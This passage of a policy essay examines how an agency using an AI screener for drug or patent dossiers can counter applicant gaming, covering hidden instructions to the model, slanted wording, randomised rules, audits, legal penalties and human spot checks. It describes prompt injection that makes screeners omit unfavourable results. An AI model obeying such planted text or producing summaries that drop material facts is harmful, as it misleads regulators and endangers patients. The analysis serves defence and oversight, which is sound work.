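In the earlier pass-mark example, passing was worth 10 and each extra point cost 1, so the chance of passing can rise by up to 10 percentage points per point of score without making rewriting worthwhile. The agency could reject everyone below 65, pass everyone above 75 and raise the chance of passing steadily in between. It would make some mistakes near 70 that a fixed mark of 80 avoids, but deserving applicants would no longer have to spend anything on rewriting.

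The lottery becomes less useful as gaming gets cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of gaining a point to 0.1, the chance of passing can rise by only one percentage point per point of score before gaming becomes worthwhile. Even if a dossier scoring 100 always passes and one scoring 0 never does, one scoring 50 passes half the time. A hidden instruction is even harder to deter this way. If it costs 3 and always works, the best and worst dossiers' chances of passing can differ by at most 30 percentage points before using it becomes worthwhile.

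*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that the best randomised rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, and is sometimes more accurate. It can't be less accurate because a fixed rule is a randomised rule whose probabilities are all 0% or 100%.

However, an agency may find it hard to stick to a lottery. Once applicants stop rewriting, the agency can see which dossiers are weak and has a reason to give all of them a full review. If applicants expect that, they will start rewriting again. Braverman and Garg prove that every lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule has this problem.

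A lottery also treats identical applicants differently, and Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid this. A company that lost a drug approval by chance would have obvious grounds for complaint. The objection is weaker if chance decides only how closely an official examines each application and every final decision follows the same standard.

Braverman and Garg propose instead that the authority apply a fixed rule to a noisy version of each applicant's features. They construct cases in which this makes decisions more accurate and fairer between groups that differ in how easily they can game the rule. An institution can more easily commit to receiving less information than to ignoring information it already has. The variation in a language model's answers is also noise, but to get the same benefit the agency would need to know how large it is and set its rule accordingly.

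### Varying the model or the questions

An agency could also vary which model reviews the dossier. Suppose a hidden instruction works on one model out of four. If the agency picks a model at random, the instruction has a 25% chance of working. If the agency runs all four and compares their answers, the manipulated answer should stand out, but this takes four times as much computation.

Varying the model works less well when the models share a weakness. In the experiment on medical manuscripts, hidden text changed more than half of the verdicts of every chatbot tested. Models also tend to favour the same writing. Pagan and colleagues measured how far nine screeners agreed on which model had written a candidate's best cover letter, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.63 when the screeners saw only the letters and 0.27 when they also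 saw the CV. Varying the model would therefore help least where the screener relies on the applicant's prose, which is also where presentational gaming should work best.

Varying the questions makes it harder for applicants to tailor a dossier to them in advance. An official might ask about liver safety in several ways, or choose from a large set of questions. To treat companies equally, the agency could ask the essential questions about every dossier and choose only the additional ones at random.

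### Why a secret rule can hurt the agency

Keeping a rule secret can increase an authority's error rate, even though secrecy looks like an obvious way to stop applicants from gaming the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* calculates the "price of opacity", which is the authority's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. The price can be positive because an authority that has raised its pass mark to allow for gaming depends on deserving applicants to reach the higher mark, and they may fall short if they don't know the rule.

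Suppose the agency wants to pass dossiers with a true score of at least 70 and has raised the pass mark to 80 but keeps it secret. If everyone guesses 79, applicants with true scores between 70 and 79 pay to raise their scores to 79 and fail by one point. Those between 79 and 80 think they are safe and fail too. If the true scores of deserving applicants are spread evenly from 70 to 100, the agency rejects a third of them because of a one-point mistake. If everyone guesses 81 instead, only those between 70 and 71 give up, about 3% of the deserving applicants.

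The study proves that secrecy increases errors whenever the share of applicants who would pass under a published rule but fail under a secret one is more than twice the published rule's error rate. In other cases secrecy can help, because it also makes some undeserving applicants fail. If the agency had left its pass mark at 70 and everyone guessed 69, applicants with true scores in the 60s would fail, as they should, but if everyone guessed 71, most of those applicants would pass. Relying on secrecy is therefore risky, because the result depends on what applicants believe.

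The researchers also ran a simulation with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform. The simulated applicants had to work out the lender's rule from other people's results. When they had seen only a few results, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and even after 4,096 results the loss was about 4 points. With little information, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a published rule. One borrower would have got a loan if she had changed nothing. Nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused too.

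Secrecy therefore favours well-connected applicants. A large drug company has seen many of the agency's decisions and may employ former officials, while a start-up filing for the first time has to guess.

Later theory mostly reaches the same conclusion. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification? (2025)*, applicants do not see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. Hiding the current rule can multiply the guaranteed upper bound on the authority's mistakes by a factor that can be larger when applicants give more weight to old rules.

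*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification (2023)* finds that an authority that picks its rule at random can do better by announcing which rule it has drawn before applicants respond, since it can then predict what they will do. This seems to conflict with the lottery in Braverman and Garg's example, which works only if applicants don't know the outcome in advance, but the two settings differ. The 2023 study looks at a long series of decisions and the worst possible sequence of applicants, while Braverman and Garg assume that the authority already knows what mix of applicants to expect.

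### Secrecy and the duty to give reasons

Public authorities often have to explain a refusal so that the applicant can correct the problem or appeal. A company that learns only that a model gave its dossier a low score can do neither. But every explanation reveals something about the criteria, so an agency that has to give reasons cannot keep its criteria secret for long. Trying to do so favours companies that apply often, because they receive more explanations. Publishing the criteria is fairer and, if the theory is right, may also be more accurate.

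*Bayesian Strategic Classification (2024)* studies authorities that release partial but truthful information about a rule. A drug agency could do this by publishing the evidence of liver safety it expects while keeping the screener's stored prompts secret.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for hidden-text checks than for review criteria. Secret criteria hurt deserving applicants, who have to guess what to aim for, but honest applicants don't need to adapt to a check for hidden instructions. If the agency penalises a company, it has to show the company the text it found, but it may not have to explain every detail of how it found it.

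It is harder to decide whether to keep the model's identity secret, because a company that knows which model is used can rehearse its wording on that model but can also check whether the model misreads its tables.

### Defences against hidden instructions and visible rewording

An agency worried about hidden instructions has good reason to combine several defences. A model that reads images of the pages doesn't receive invisible text, a file check reveals that text to the official, and a well-trained model should ignore most instructions that still get through. None of these defences works against a company that writes "well tolerated" at the head of every section, because those words are visible and are not an instruction.

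Randomisation offers some protection against visible rewording, but this protection weakens as AI makes rewriting easier. Secret criteria may confuse companies that game the screener, but they confuse honest newcomers at least as much.

A form with fixed fields looks more promising, because a field for the number of patients with liver strain leaves no room for persuasive wording. It is an extreme version of the approach Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe, which gives less weight to features that are easy to fake. The form still depends on the numbers in the dossier, so if the company reports only four of the nine liver cases, the form will record four.

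## Audits of applicants' claims and the penalties behind them

If a company reports only four of its nine liver cases, the agency can find the other five only by looking outside the dossier. An audit compares the company's claims with independent evidence, such as patients' records at the hospitals that ran the migraine trial. A company that expects an audit has less to gain from lying, so the agency can rely on claims that would otherwise be too easy to fake.

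### Auditing at random

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study agencies that score people partly on what they report about themselves, such as a history of drug use in an application for housing. They prove that without audits, a fixed scoring rule removes every reason to lie only if it ignores these reports. If applicants can change an answer without effort or penalty, and one answer scores higher than another, someone will gain by falsely giving the higher-scoring one. A drug regulator can't ignore what applicants report, because most of the evidence about a new drug comes from the company that wants to sell it.

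In their model, an audit always reveals the truth, and an applicant caught lying loses the prize and pays a fine. When everyone above a pass mark succeeds, the agency leaves the least to gain from lying by auditing at random, with equal chances, among all the applicants who could have gained by lying. If it audited some of their claims less often, liars would make those claims. It should skip applicants who had no reason to lie. For example, if the migraine tablet would win approval even with 20 liver cases, the agency can audit someone else instead.

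When an agency uses a screener, random selection also prevents an applicant's wording from affecting the chance of inspection. FDA staff can use Elsa to help choose sites for inspection. If that choice depends on a model's rating of how worrying the dossier is, soft wording could make an inspection less likely as well as make the summary more favorable. However, the proof is about deterrence, and an agency that wants to catch fraud already under way may do better by following up specific tips.

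The arithmetic is simple when a fixed number of applicants win, as in a public tender. Suppose there are k winners, the agency audits B of them at random, and the fine is c times the value of the prize. A liar who would otherwise win nothing keeps the prize with probability 1 − B/k and pays the fine with probability B/k. On average, the lie is worth

1 − (1 + c)B/k

prizes, so lying does not pay when (1 + c)B/k is at least 1. With 100 winners and a fine of three times the prize, the agency needs 25 audits. With no fine it would have to audit all 100, and with a fine of nine times the prize it would need only 10.

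Estornell and colleagues ask whether one applicant would gain by lying while everyone else is honest. Their result therefore describes how to maintain honesty among applicants, but it may not be enough to restore honesty where lying is already common.

### The deterrence condition

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add the possibility that an applicant can earn a better score honestly. In their example, a loan applicant just short of the pass mark can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate its income for 0.3 or overstate its assets for 0.2. Getting the loan is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so the stakes, the difference between the two, are 2. Each faked claim therefore costs the amount listed plus twice the audit rate.

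| Share of fakes that audits detect | Overstating assets | Inflating income | Earning the credential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

At 5% the applicant overstates its assets, and at 40% it earns the credential. The break-even rate is 20%, because faking assets saves 0.4 compared with the honest route, and 20% of 2 is 0.4. In general, gaming stops paying when

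chance of detection × stakes ≥ what the applicant saves by gaming

This is the deterrence condition. Doubling the stakes to 4 would halve the required detection rate to 10%.

Some applicants cannot reach the pass mark honestly. For them, a successful fake is worth the whole loan minus the cost of faking, or 0.8, and deterring them takes a detection rate of 40%. Once deterred, they give up instead of improving. Some drug companies are in this position, since more work on the dossier cannot make a harmful tablet safe.

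The audits also have to cover every kind of faking that benefits applicants. If the lender caught 40% of false asset claims but never checked income, the applicant would inflate its income for 0.3. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best way to divide a fixed number of inspections is NP-hard when applicants can choose among several overlapping tricks.

### When more auditing does harm

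Now suppose that audits can make mistakes, and wrongly condemn one in ten of the honest applicants they check. Half of all applicants are qualified, and the rest can pass only by faking at a cost of 0.2. With no audits, every unqualified applicant gets through and the lender is right half of the time. If it audits 40% of applicants, nobody fakes and it wrongly rejects 4% of the qualified ones, so 98% of its decisions are correct. If it audits 80%, there is no more faking to deter, but it wrongly rejects 8% of the qualified applicants and its accuracy falls to 96%.

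Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that in a simple model like this one, accuracy is highest at the audit rate that just deters gaming. With enough auditing and harsh enough penalties, even honest applicants stop applying. Real applicants differ in what they stand to lose, so no single rate stops all gaming. A uniform audit deters those with the most to lose first, and deterring the rest may not be worth the extra auditing. Some gaming can therefore remain even at the best audit rate.

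Frequent audits with mild penalties and rare audits with severe ones can both meet the deterrence condition, but they affect honest applicants differently. In the example, raising the stakes from 2 to 20 would cut the necessary audit rate from 40% to 4%. Auditors would then wrongly accuse 0.4% of honest applicants instead of 4%, but each accused applicant would lose ten times as much. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, the total harm would be ten times greater. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an authority that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few audits, while one that counts it prefers more audits and milder penalties. A drug regulator has an extra reason to count this harm because patients also lose if a false accusation delays a useful drug.

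All of this assumes that applicants know the audit rate and that the authority sticks to it. If audits are secret, applicants respond to the rate they expect. An agency that audits 20% of dossiers but lets companies believe it audits 5% spends money on the extra audits but deters companies only as much as a 5% rate would.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The models also assume that auditors report what they find. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on what makes auditors report truthfully, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to file yearly pollution audits by private firms that the factories chose and paid. A typical audit cost about 24,000 rupees, less than the researchers' estimate of the cost of taking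 the required samples, so some auditors were probably not measuring anything.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
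- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory complying with the pollution standard, and many readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which is good evidence that the incentives, rather than the choice of auditors, made the difference.

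The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much the repeat readings would have achieved without random assignment or better pay. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat readings would do little, for example, if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. They do have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

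A smokestack reading is easier to repeat than a clinical trial that may have taken years. The conflict of interest is more similar, since medical device companies also pay the outside laboratories whose bad data has worried the FDA. The FDA could assign laboratories at random and have a second laboratory repeat some of the tests, although companies would probably object to losing control over cost and timing.

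### What the FDA can do to a dishonest applicant

The FDA's main policy on dishonest applications came out of a scandal over generic drugs. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal payments and eleven companies had submitted false data, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). Under the policy, the agency can stop reviewing the science in a company's applications until it is satisfied that the data are reliable. If the agency finds fraudulent data, it ordinarily refuses or withdraws approval, even if the company offers corrected figures. The company must then file a new application, and its most senior responsible official must certify that the application is true.

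The staff procedures for the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* define a wrongful act as "any act that may subvert the integrity of the review process". A hidden instruction to a language model screener fits that definition, whether or not it worked. The procedures also treat the acts of a company's employees and agents as its own, so a company could not avoid responsibility by blaming the contractor that assembled the file.

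The policy's main sanction, suspending review, is harder to apply because the FDA generally needs evidence that the misconduct amounts to a pattern or practice and casts serious doubt on the data. If the migraine company hides an instruction but reports all nine liver cases correctly, it can argue that its data are reliable. The FDA could reply that a company willing to deceive the software might deceive the agency elsewhere. The procedures partly support that reply, because they list untrustworthy personnel among the problems that undermine confidence in all of a company's applications. But the FDA would still have to connect the instruction to the data, and under the procedures, ordinary review is the preferred way to handle a problem in a single application.

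The FDA can act against selective reporting more easily than selective emphasis. Under the procedures, omitting a material fact counts as making an untrue statement, which covers a company that reports only four of the nine cases. A company that reports all nine but calls the tablet "well tolerated" has omitted nothing. A reviewer can reject the phrase and ask for different wording, but it would be hard to prove the phrase is a false statement of fact.

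Criminal law may reach further. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully conceal a material fact from the federal government by any "trick, scheme, or device". The section exempts what parties to a court case submit to the judge, but not what companies file with an agency. A hidden instruction to leave liver results out of a summary looks like a trick for concealing a material fact. The company's lawyers would answer that the company concealed nothing, because the results are in the dossier for anyone to read. Prosecutors might have a stronger case arguing that the instruction itself was the material fact, since an official who knew about it would not have trusted the summary.

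*21 U.S.C. § 335b* (2024) allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $1 million for a company for each false statement or wrongful failure to disclose in a generic drug application. The FDA must also withdraw approval of a generic drug if the approval was obtained or sped up through fraud, according to the statute as published by GovInfo. Another section on GovInfo allows the agency to bar people from the industry after certain convictions if their conduct undermined drug regulation.

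The deterrence condition suggests that the $1 million fine adds little. Suppose approval is worth $100 million, faking costs nothing and an honest application would fail. If a company would lose only the approval and the fine, a total of $101 million, the agency would have to catch 99% of fakes to deter it. If a larger company would also lose $900 million because the agency suspended review of its other products, its total loss would be about $1 billion, and a 10% chance of getting caught would be enough. Suspending review is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the fine for a company with many products, but not for a start-up with one. Prison might still deter the people who run the start-up, even if penalties on the company don't.

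The FDA has rarely carried out this threat in recent years, so companies have few examples to deter them. Its *Application Integrity Policy List* names 11 firms, five of them out of business, and the revision history shows no additions after October 2011. Serious fraud may have become rare, or the agency may handle it in other ways.

Insiders who report misconduct could raise the chance of detection. The statute on generic drugs lets the health department pay an informant up to $250,000 or half the penalty, whichever is less. A similar reward for all drugs might work well against hidden instructions, because an employee or contractor has to put them in the file and colleagues may find out.

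### The patent applicant's duty of candour

Patent applicants have a broader duty of honesty. *Duty to disclose information material to patentability*, a US federal regulation, requires inventors, their lawyers and others closely involved in an application to treat the patent office with "candor and good faith". The office must refuse a patent if anyone committed or attempted fraud on it in connection with the application. Because attempts count, the office would not have to show that a hidden instruction changed the examiner's search, but it would still have to show that hiding the instruction was fraud.

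Under a second rule, the eCFR's *Signature and certificate for correspondence filed in the Office*, anyone who files a paper certifies that it has no improper purpose. If the certificate is false, the office can strike the paper, give it less weight, end the proceedings or refer a lawyer for discipline. Secretly steering an examiner's software is probably an improper purpose, even if every statement about the invention is true. Of the American rules discussed here, this one best fits a hidden instruction placed beside true data.

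The harshest consequence, an unenforceable patent, is harder to obtain. Bush and Gray explain that a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence that the applicant meant to deceive and that the office would not have granted the patent otherwise. If the invention was new, a hidden instruction probably made no difference to the outcome. However, the appeals court for patent cases made an exception in 2011 for "affirmative egregious misconduct", according to *Federal Circuit Changes Standards*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Oblon. Another firm, Klarquist, quotes an example from the case law, an unmistakably false affidavit, and adds that the exception does not cover leaving information out. Planting an instruction is more likely to fall under the exception than staying silent, because it is a deliberate act, but a court would have to decide whether it is as bad as a false affidavit.

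The duty of candour also covers selective reporting. The law firm WSGR describes a case in which a court held a patent unenforceable because the applicant had withheld experimental data to deceive the office, and warns that applicants must disclose experiments that contradict the ones they rely on. An applicant that discloses everything but emphasises the favourable experiments faces less risk, because under the rule the duty to disclose is satisfied once the office has all the material information. The USPTO has described candour and good faith as a broader duty than disclosure and chose not to define all the conduct it covers. Extreme emphasis could therefore still be punished, but applicants have little guidance on how much is allowed.

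A hidden instruction in a patent file might come from a competitor rather than the applicant. Bush and Gray point out that competitors can submit earlier publications to the patent office while an application is pending, and that they benefit if the patent ends up narrow. A competitor could plant hidden text in one of these publications. If the office punished applicants for any hidden text in their files, it could punish an applicant for text a competitor had planted.

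### What a check of the data cannot find

Suppose FDA inspectors audit the migraine trial by comparing the dossier with the hospitals' records. They confirm all nine liver cases in the tablet group and both in the placebo group. The company passes, even if it has hidden an instruction in the file or written "well tolerated" at the top of every section.

| What the company does | Would a check against trial records find it? | How well the FDA's rules reach it |
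| --- | --- | --- |
| Alters the liver results | Yes | Well |
| Reports four of the nine cases | Yes | Well, if the omission is material |
| Leaves out a second trial | Only if inspectors learn of the trial | Well, once they know |
| Reports all nine cases but stresses good tolerance | No | Poorly |
| Hides an instruction beside true data | No | A wrongful act, but suspending review needs doubts about the data |

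Such emphasis can mislead a model. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) tested 22 language models on medical abstracts with spin, meaning wording that makes a trial's results look better than they were. The models were more susceptible to spin than human experts were, and some of it appeared in the plain-language summaries they wrote. The data in such an abstract can be accurate, so an audit of the data would not help. It could do harm if an official took a clean audit as a reason to trust the summary.

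Stricter data audits may also encourage flattering prose. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, an applicant facing asset audits fakes its income instead. If the FDA audited trial data more often, altering results would become riskier but flattering prose would not, so companies that would have altered their results might put more effort into the prose. This would still be an improvement, because the dossier would contain the true figures.

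An agency can extend audits to hidden instructions fairly easily, because it can check the file for the text itself without relying on the data. Emphasis is harder to audit. Yun found that the models could generally recognise spin, and that suitable prompts reduced its effect on their answers, so a screener could flag slanted passages for an official. But no independent record settles whether "well tolerated" fairly describes nine liver cases in 300 patients, and two honest experts could disagree. Penalties for emphasis would therefore fall on many honest companies, and heavier penalties would only make those mistakes more harmful.

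## Human spot checks of what the model reports

An agency can have someone read the dossier without the model and compare that person's account with the model's. The comparison can show whether wording such as "well tolerated" changes what the agency's officials conclude.

### Three ways to involve a person

Usually, an official reads the model's summary, looks up some passages and signs off. Alternatively, the official can read the file and record a verdict before opening the summary. Or the agency can keep its usual process and spot-check it by having someone read a random sample of files in full without the model.

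An official who looks up only what the summary mentions can catch an invented figure but not an omission. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, points out that a text doesn't show what is missing from it, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that a summary can reverse the meaning of its source even if every statement in it comes from that source. It cites a study of clinical summaries in which omissions (3.45%) were more than twice as common as inventions (1.47%).

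A reviewer who reads every file before seeing the model's report reaches a verdict that the model has not influenced, but gives up most of the time the model was meant to save. Spot checks also produce an uninfluenced verdict and save that time, but they cover few files. With either method, the applicant's own prose can still mislead the reviewer.

### How often people miss a model's mistakes

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Because the errors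 affected only half of the cases, the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to checking a dossier. They asked 2,784 people to compare emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, with the tables in company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that couldn't be recognised without understanding the reporting rules. A small bonus for accuracy made no difference. Participants let more errors through when they had to supply the right figure, so reviewers may report fewer disagreements with a model if their agency demands a written justification for each one.

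Legal experts can also be misled at first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models wrote judgments for the entrance exam of Poland's public procurement appeals board. The judgments initially looked legally valid to the exam's jury, although they often contained serious citation errors, such as references to statutes that do not exist.

Not every study finds over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and found them nearly indistinguishable. But these doctors also saw the patients, so unlike an official who reads only a summary, they had information that did not depend on the chatbot.

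### Whether expertise, explanations and citations help

Expertise reduces over-reliance on AI but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which may have encouraged trust.

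Explanations do not always help people catch a model's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when the AI showed visual explanations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A page reference to the liver table should therefore help more than a paragraph on why the model rated the tablet safe.

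Cited sources can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a model's answer with its sources, and then decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to.

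These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. But they are a reason for caution about the FDA's reliance on citations in Elsa, especially because a dossier summary cites the applicant's own documents, whereas the physicians' sources were guidelines, textbooks and case reports.

### What changes when people judge first

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate products on a five-point scale after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. By the study's estimates, the summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points if they read it before the reviews and 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People also underestimated the summary's effect. It influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases,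 but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%.

Negative summaries influenced people much more than positive ones. A flattering summary of a dossier can still help an applicant, because it works largely by leaving out bad news, the kind of information that influenced people most.

Reading the AI's answer first may do no harm on average when the AI is usually right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see a model's diagnosis either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and the others 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians scored 75% without AI. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show which order is safer when someone has manipulated the model.

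In the trial, clinicians who judged a case before the model did pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model's supposedly independent analysis appeared to follow those answers. An agency that wants two separate opinions therefore also has to keep the official's verdict from the model.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person settles any disagreement. In simulations using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of false news, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. People who disagreed with the AI mostly kept their own view. This was right in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong, but it meant that they adopted the AI's correct advice only 34%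 of the time.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the independent scheme was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. This matters for gaming because an applicant who manipulates a screener is trying to make it wrong. But a hidden instruction misleads the model without making the case harder for a person, so a second reader should be less likely to repeat that error than one caused by slanted wording, which can sway the model and both readers.

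### Whether oversight rules protect weak tools

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. A rule requiring human review makes a flawed tool look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to frontline staff. If Elsa left out the nine liver cases, for example, the reviewer who signed would be blamed for not noticing. Green wants agencies to produce evidence, before adopting a tool, that their staff can oversee it.

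*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current American policy on government AI. Williams finds that New York's court system and bar associations ask for error rates that nobody has measured, and meanwhile rely on training, checklists and careful review.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reply in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated systems' errors in some settings. They argue that oversight can work if the person has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls their own actions and wants to reduce the risk. An official who signs after reading a summary usually has the power to refuse approval but may not know what the summary left out.

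Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. They propose layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs while others look for patterns across many cases and change the system. Spot checks are the second kind of work. They can also supply some of the evidence Green asks for, if the agency is willing to withdraw the tool when the results are bad.

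### What a sample of 100 files can find

Suppose an agency receives 2,000 files a year, applicants have manipulated 1% of them, and staff read 100 chosen at random. The chance that all 100 are clean is about 37% (0.99^100), so readers who spot every manipulated file they read would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If they spot only half, the chance is 39%.

Each offender is much less likely to be caught. It has a 5% chance of being sampled and, if sampled, a 50% chance that the reader notices, so its overall chance of being caught is 2.5%. By the deterrence condition, to be deterred it must stand to lose at least 40 times what it would gain.

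| Files read out of 2,000 | Chance of finding at least one, perfect readers | Same, if readers notice half | One offender's chance of being caught, if readers notice half | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 2.5% | 40 |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 7.5% | 13 |
| 600 | over 99% | 95% | 15% | 7 |
| 2,000 | 100% | nearly 100% | 50% | 2 |

An agency can thus learn that gaming occurs long before it can deter applicants from trying it. Learning this depends mainly on how many files staff read, while deterrence depends on the share of all files they read. If the agency received 20,000 files and still read 100, its chance of finding a manipulated one would stay about the same, but each offender's risk of being caught would fall to 0.25%, and the loss needed to deter them would rise to 400 times the gain.

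Finding one case can still deter offenders if it lets the agency find similar ones. Suppose all 20 offenders use the same hidden sentence, and the agency searches every file for it once a reader has found one example. Each offender then has about a 39% chance of being caught, and a loss of about two and a half times the gain is enough to deter it. Slanted wording is harder to search for, because companies phrase it differently and honest ones use some of the same words.

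A spot check that finds no manipulation is weaker evidence than it seems. If readers who catch every case find none in 100 files, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 60 files in 2,000. If they catch only half of the cases, the rate could be as high as about 6%.

Sampling suits agencies that handle many similar files. An agency that decides 50 major drug applications a year would read only two or three in a 5% sample, and would learn almost nothing about a problem that affects 1% of files. Such an agency would do better to have officials read the most important sections of every dossier before they see the model's summary.

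### What to compare and which files to choose

The Connecticut judge found hidden text by noticing white space on paper, but a reader who sees only the page will miss most hidden text. A spot check should therefore compare the visible page, the extracted text, the model's summary and the reader's own assessment.

| Comparison | What a difference could mean |
| --- | --- |
| Visible page and extracted text | Hidden text, a scanning error or tags for blind readers |
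| Extracted text and model's summary | A passage the software missed, an invention, or an instruction the model followed |
| Model's summary and reader's verdict | An omission, slanted wording or an honest disagreement |

The reader should record a verdict before seeing the model's summary, preferably in the same fields the model fills in, such as the number of patients with liver strain. The agency needs to keep the summary the official used, because a new run may give a different answer. If the reader and the model disagree, a second reader can judge the file without knowing which verdict came from the model. To test whether wording caused the difference, the agency can replace "well tolerated" with a plain statement of the nine cases and run both versions through the model several times.

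The agency also has to measure what share of manipulated files its readers notice, since the 50% in the example is assumed. To do this, it can mix practice files with known alterations into the readers' work. The rate will probably vary with the type of manipulation, as it did with the type of error in Beck and colleagues' experiment. At the 82% detection rate that experiment found for simple errors, an offender in the example would need to lose 24 times its gain, and at 31%, about 65 times.

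A random sample gives the clearest estimate of how common gaming is, but the agency can catch more offenders by reading more of the files that the model judged favourably. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 files got a favourable summary, including all 20 manipulated ones. If staff read 80 of those 500 and 20 of the rest, and notice half of the manipulated files they read, their chance of finding at least one offender is 80%, compared with 39% for a random sample of 100. Each offender's risk of being caught rises from 2.5% to 8%. Applicants can't easily avoid this, because they want a favourable summary. The agency should still choose files at random within each group, and include some from the rest in case manipulated files are there too. To estimate the overall rate of gaming, it must also correct for having read more of the favourable files.

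### When there are too few readers

If a full reading takes 40 hours, 100 files take 4,000 hours, which would occupy a little over two full-time reviewers for a year. An agency as short of staff as the FDA would be tempted to assign those reviewers to applications with deadlines instead. Cutting the sample from 100 files to 25 would reduce the chance of finding any manipulation from 39% to 12%, and an offender would need to lose 160 times its gain to be deterred.

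Shortages also affect the ordinary sign-off. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green has described overseers as having many cases to review on a tight schedule. It is less certain that time pressure makes people trust a machine more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced that reliance. But even a sceptical official cannot find an omission without time to open the dossier.

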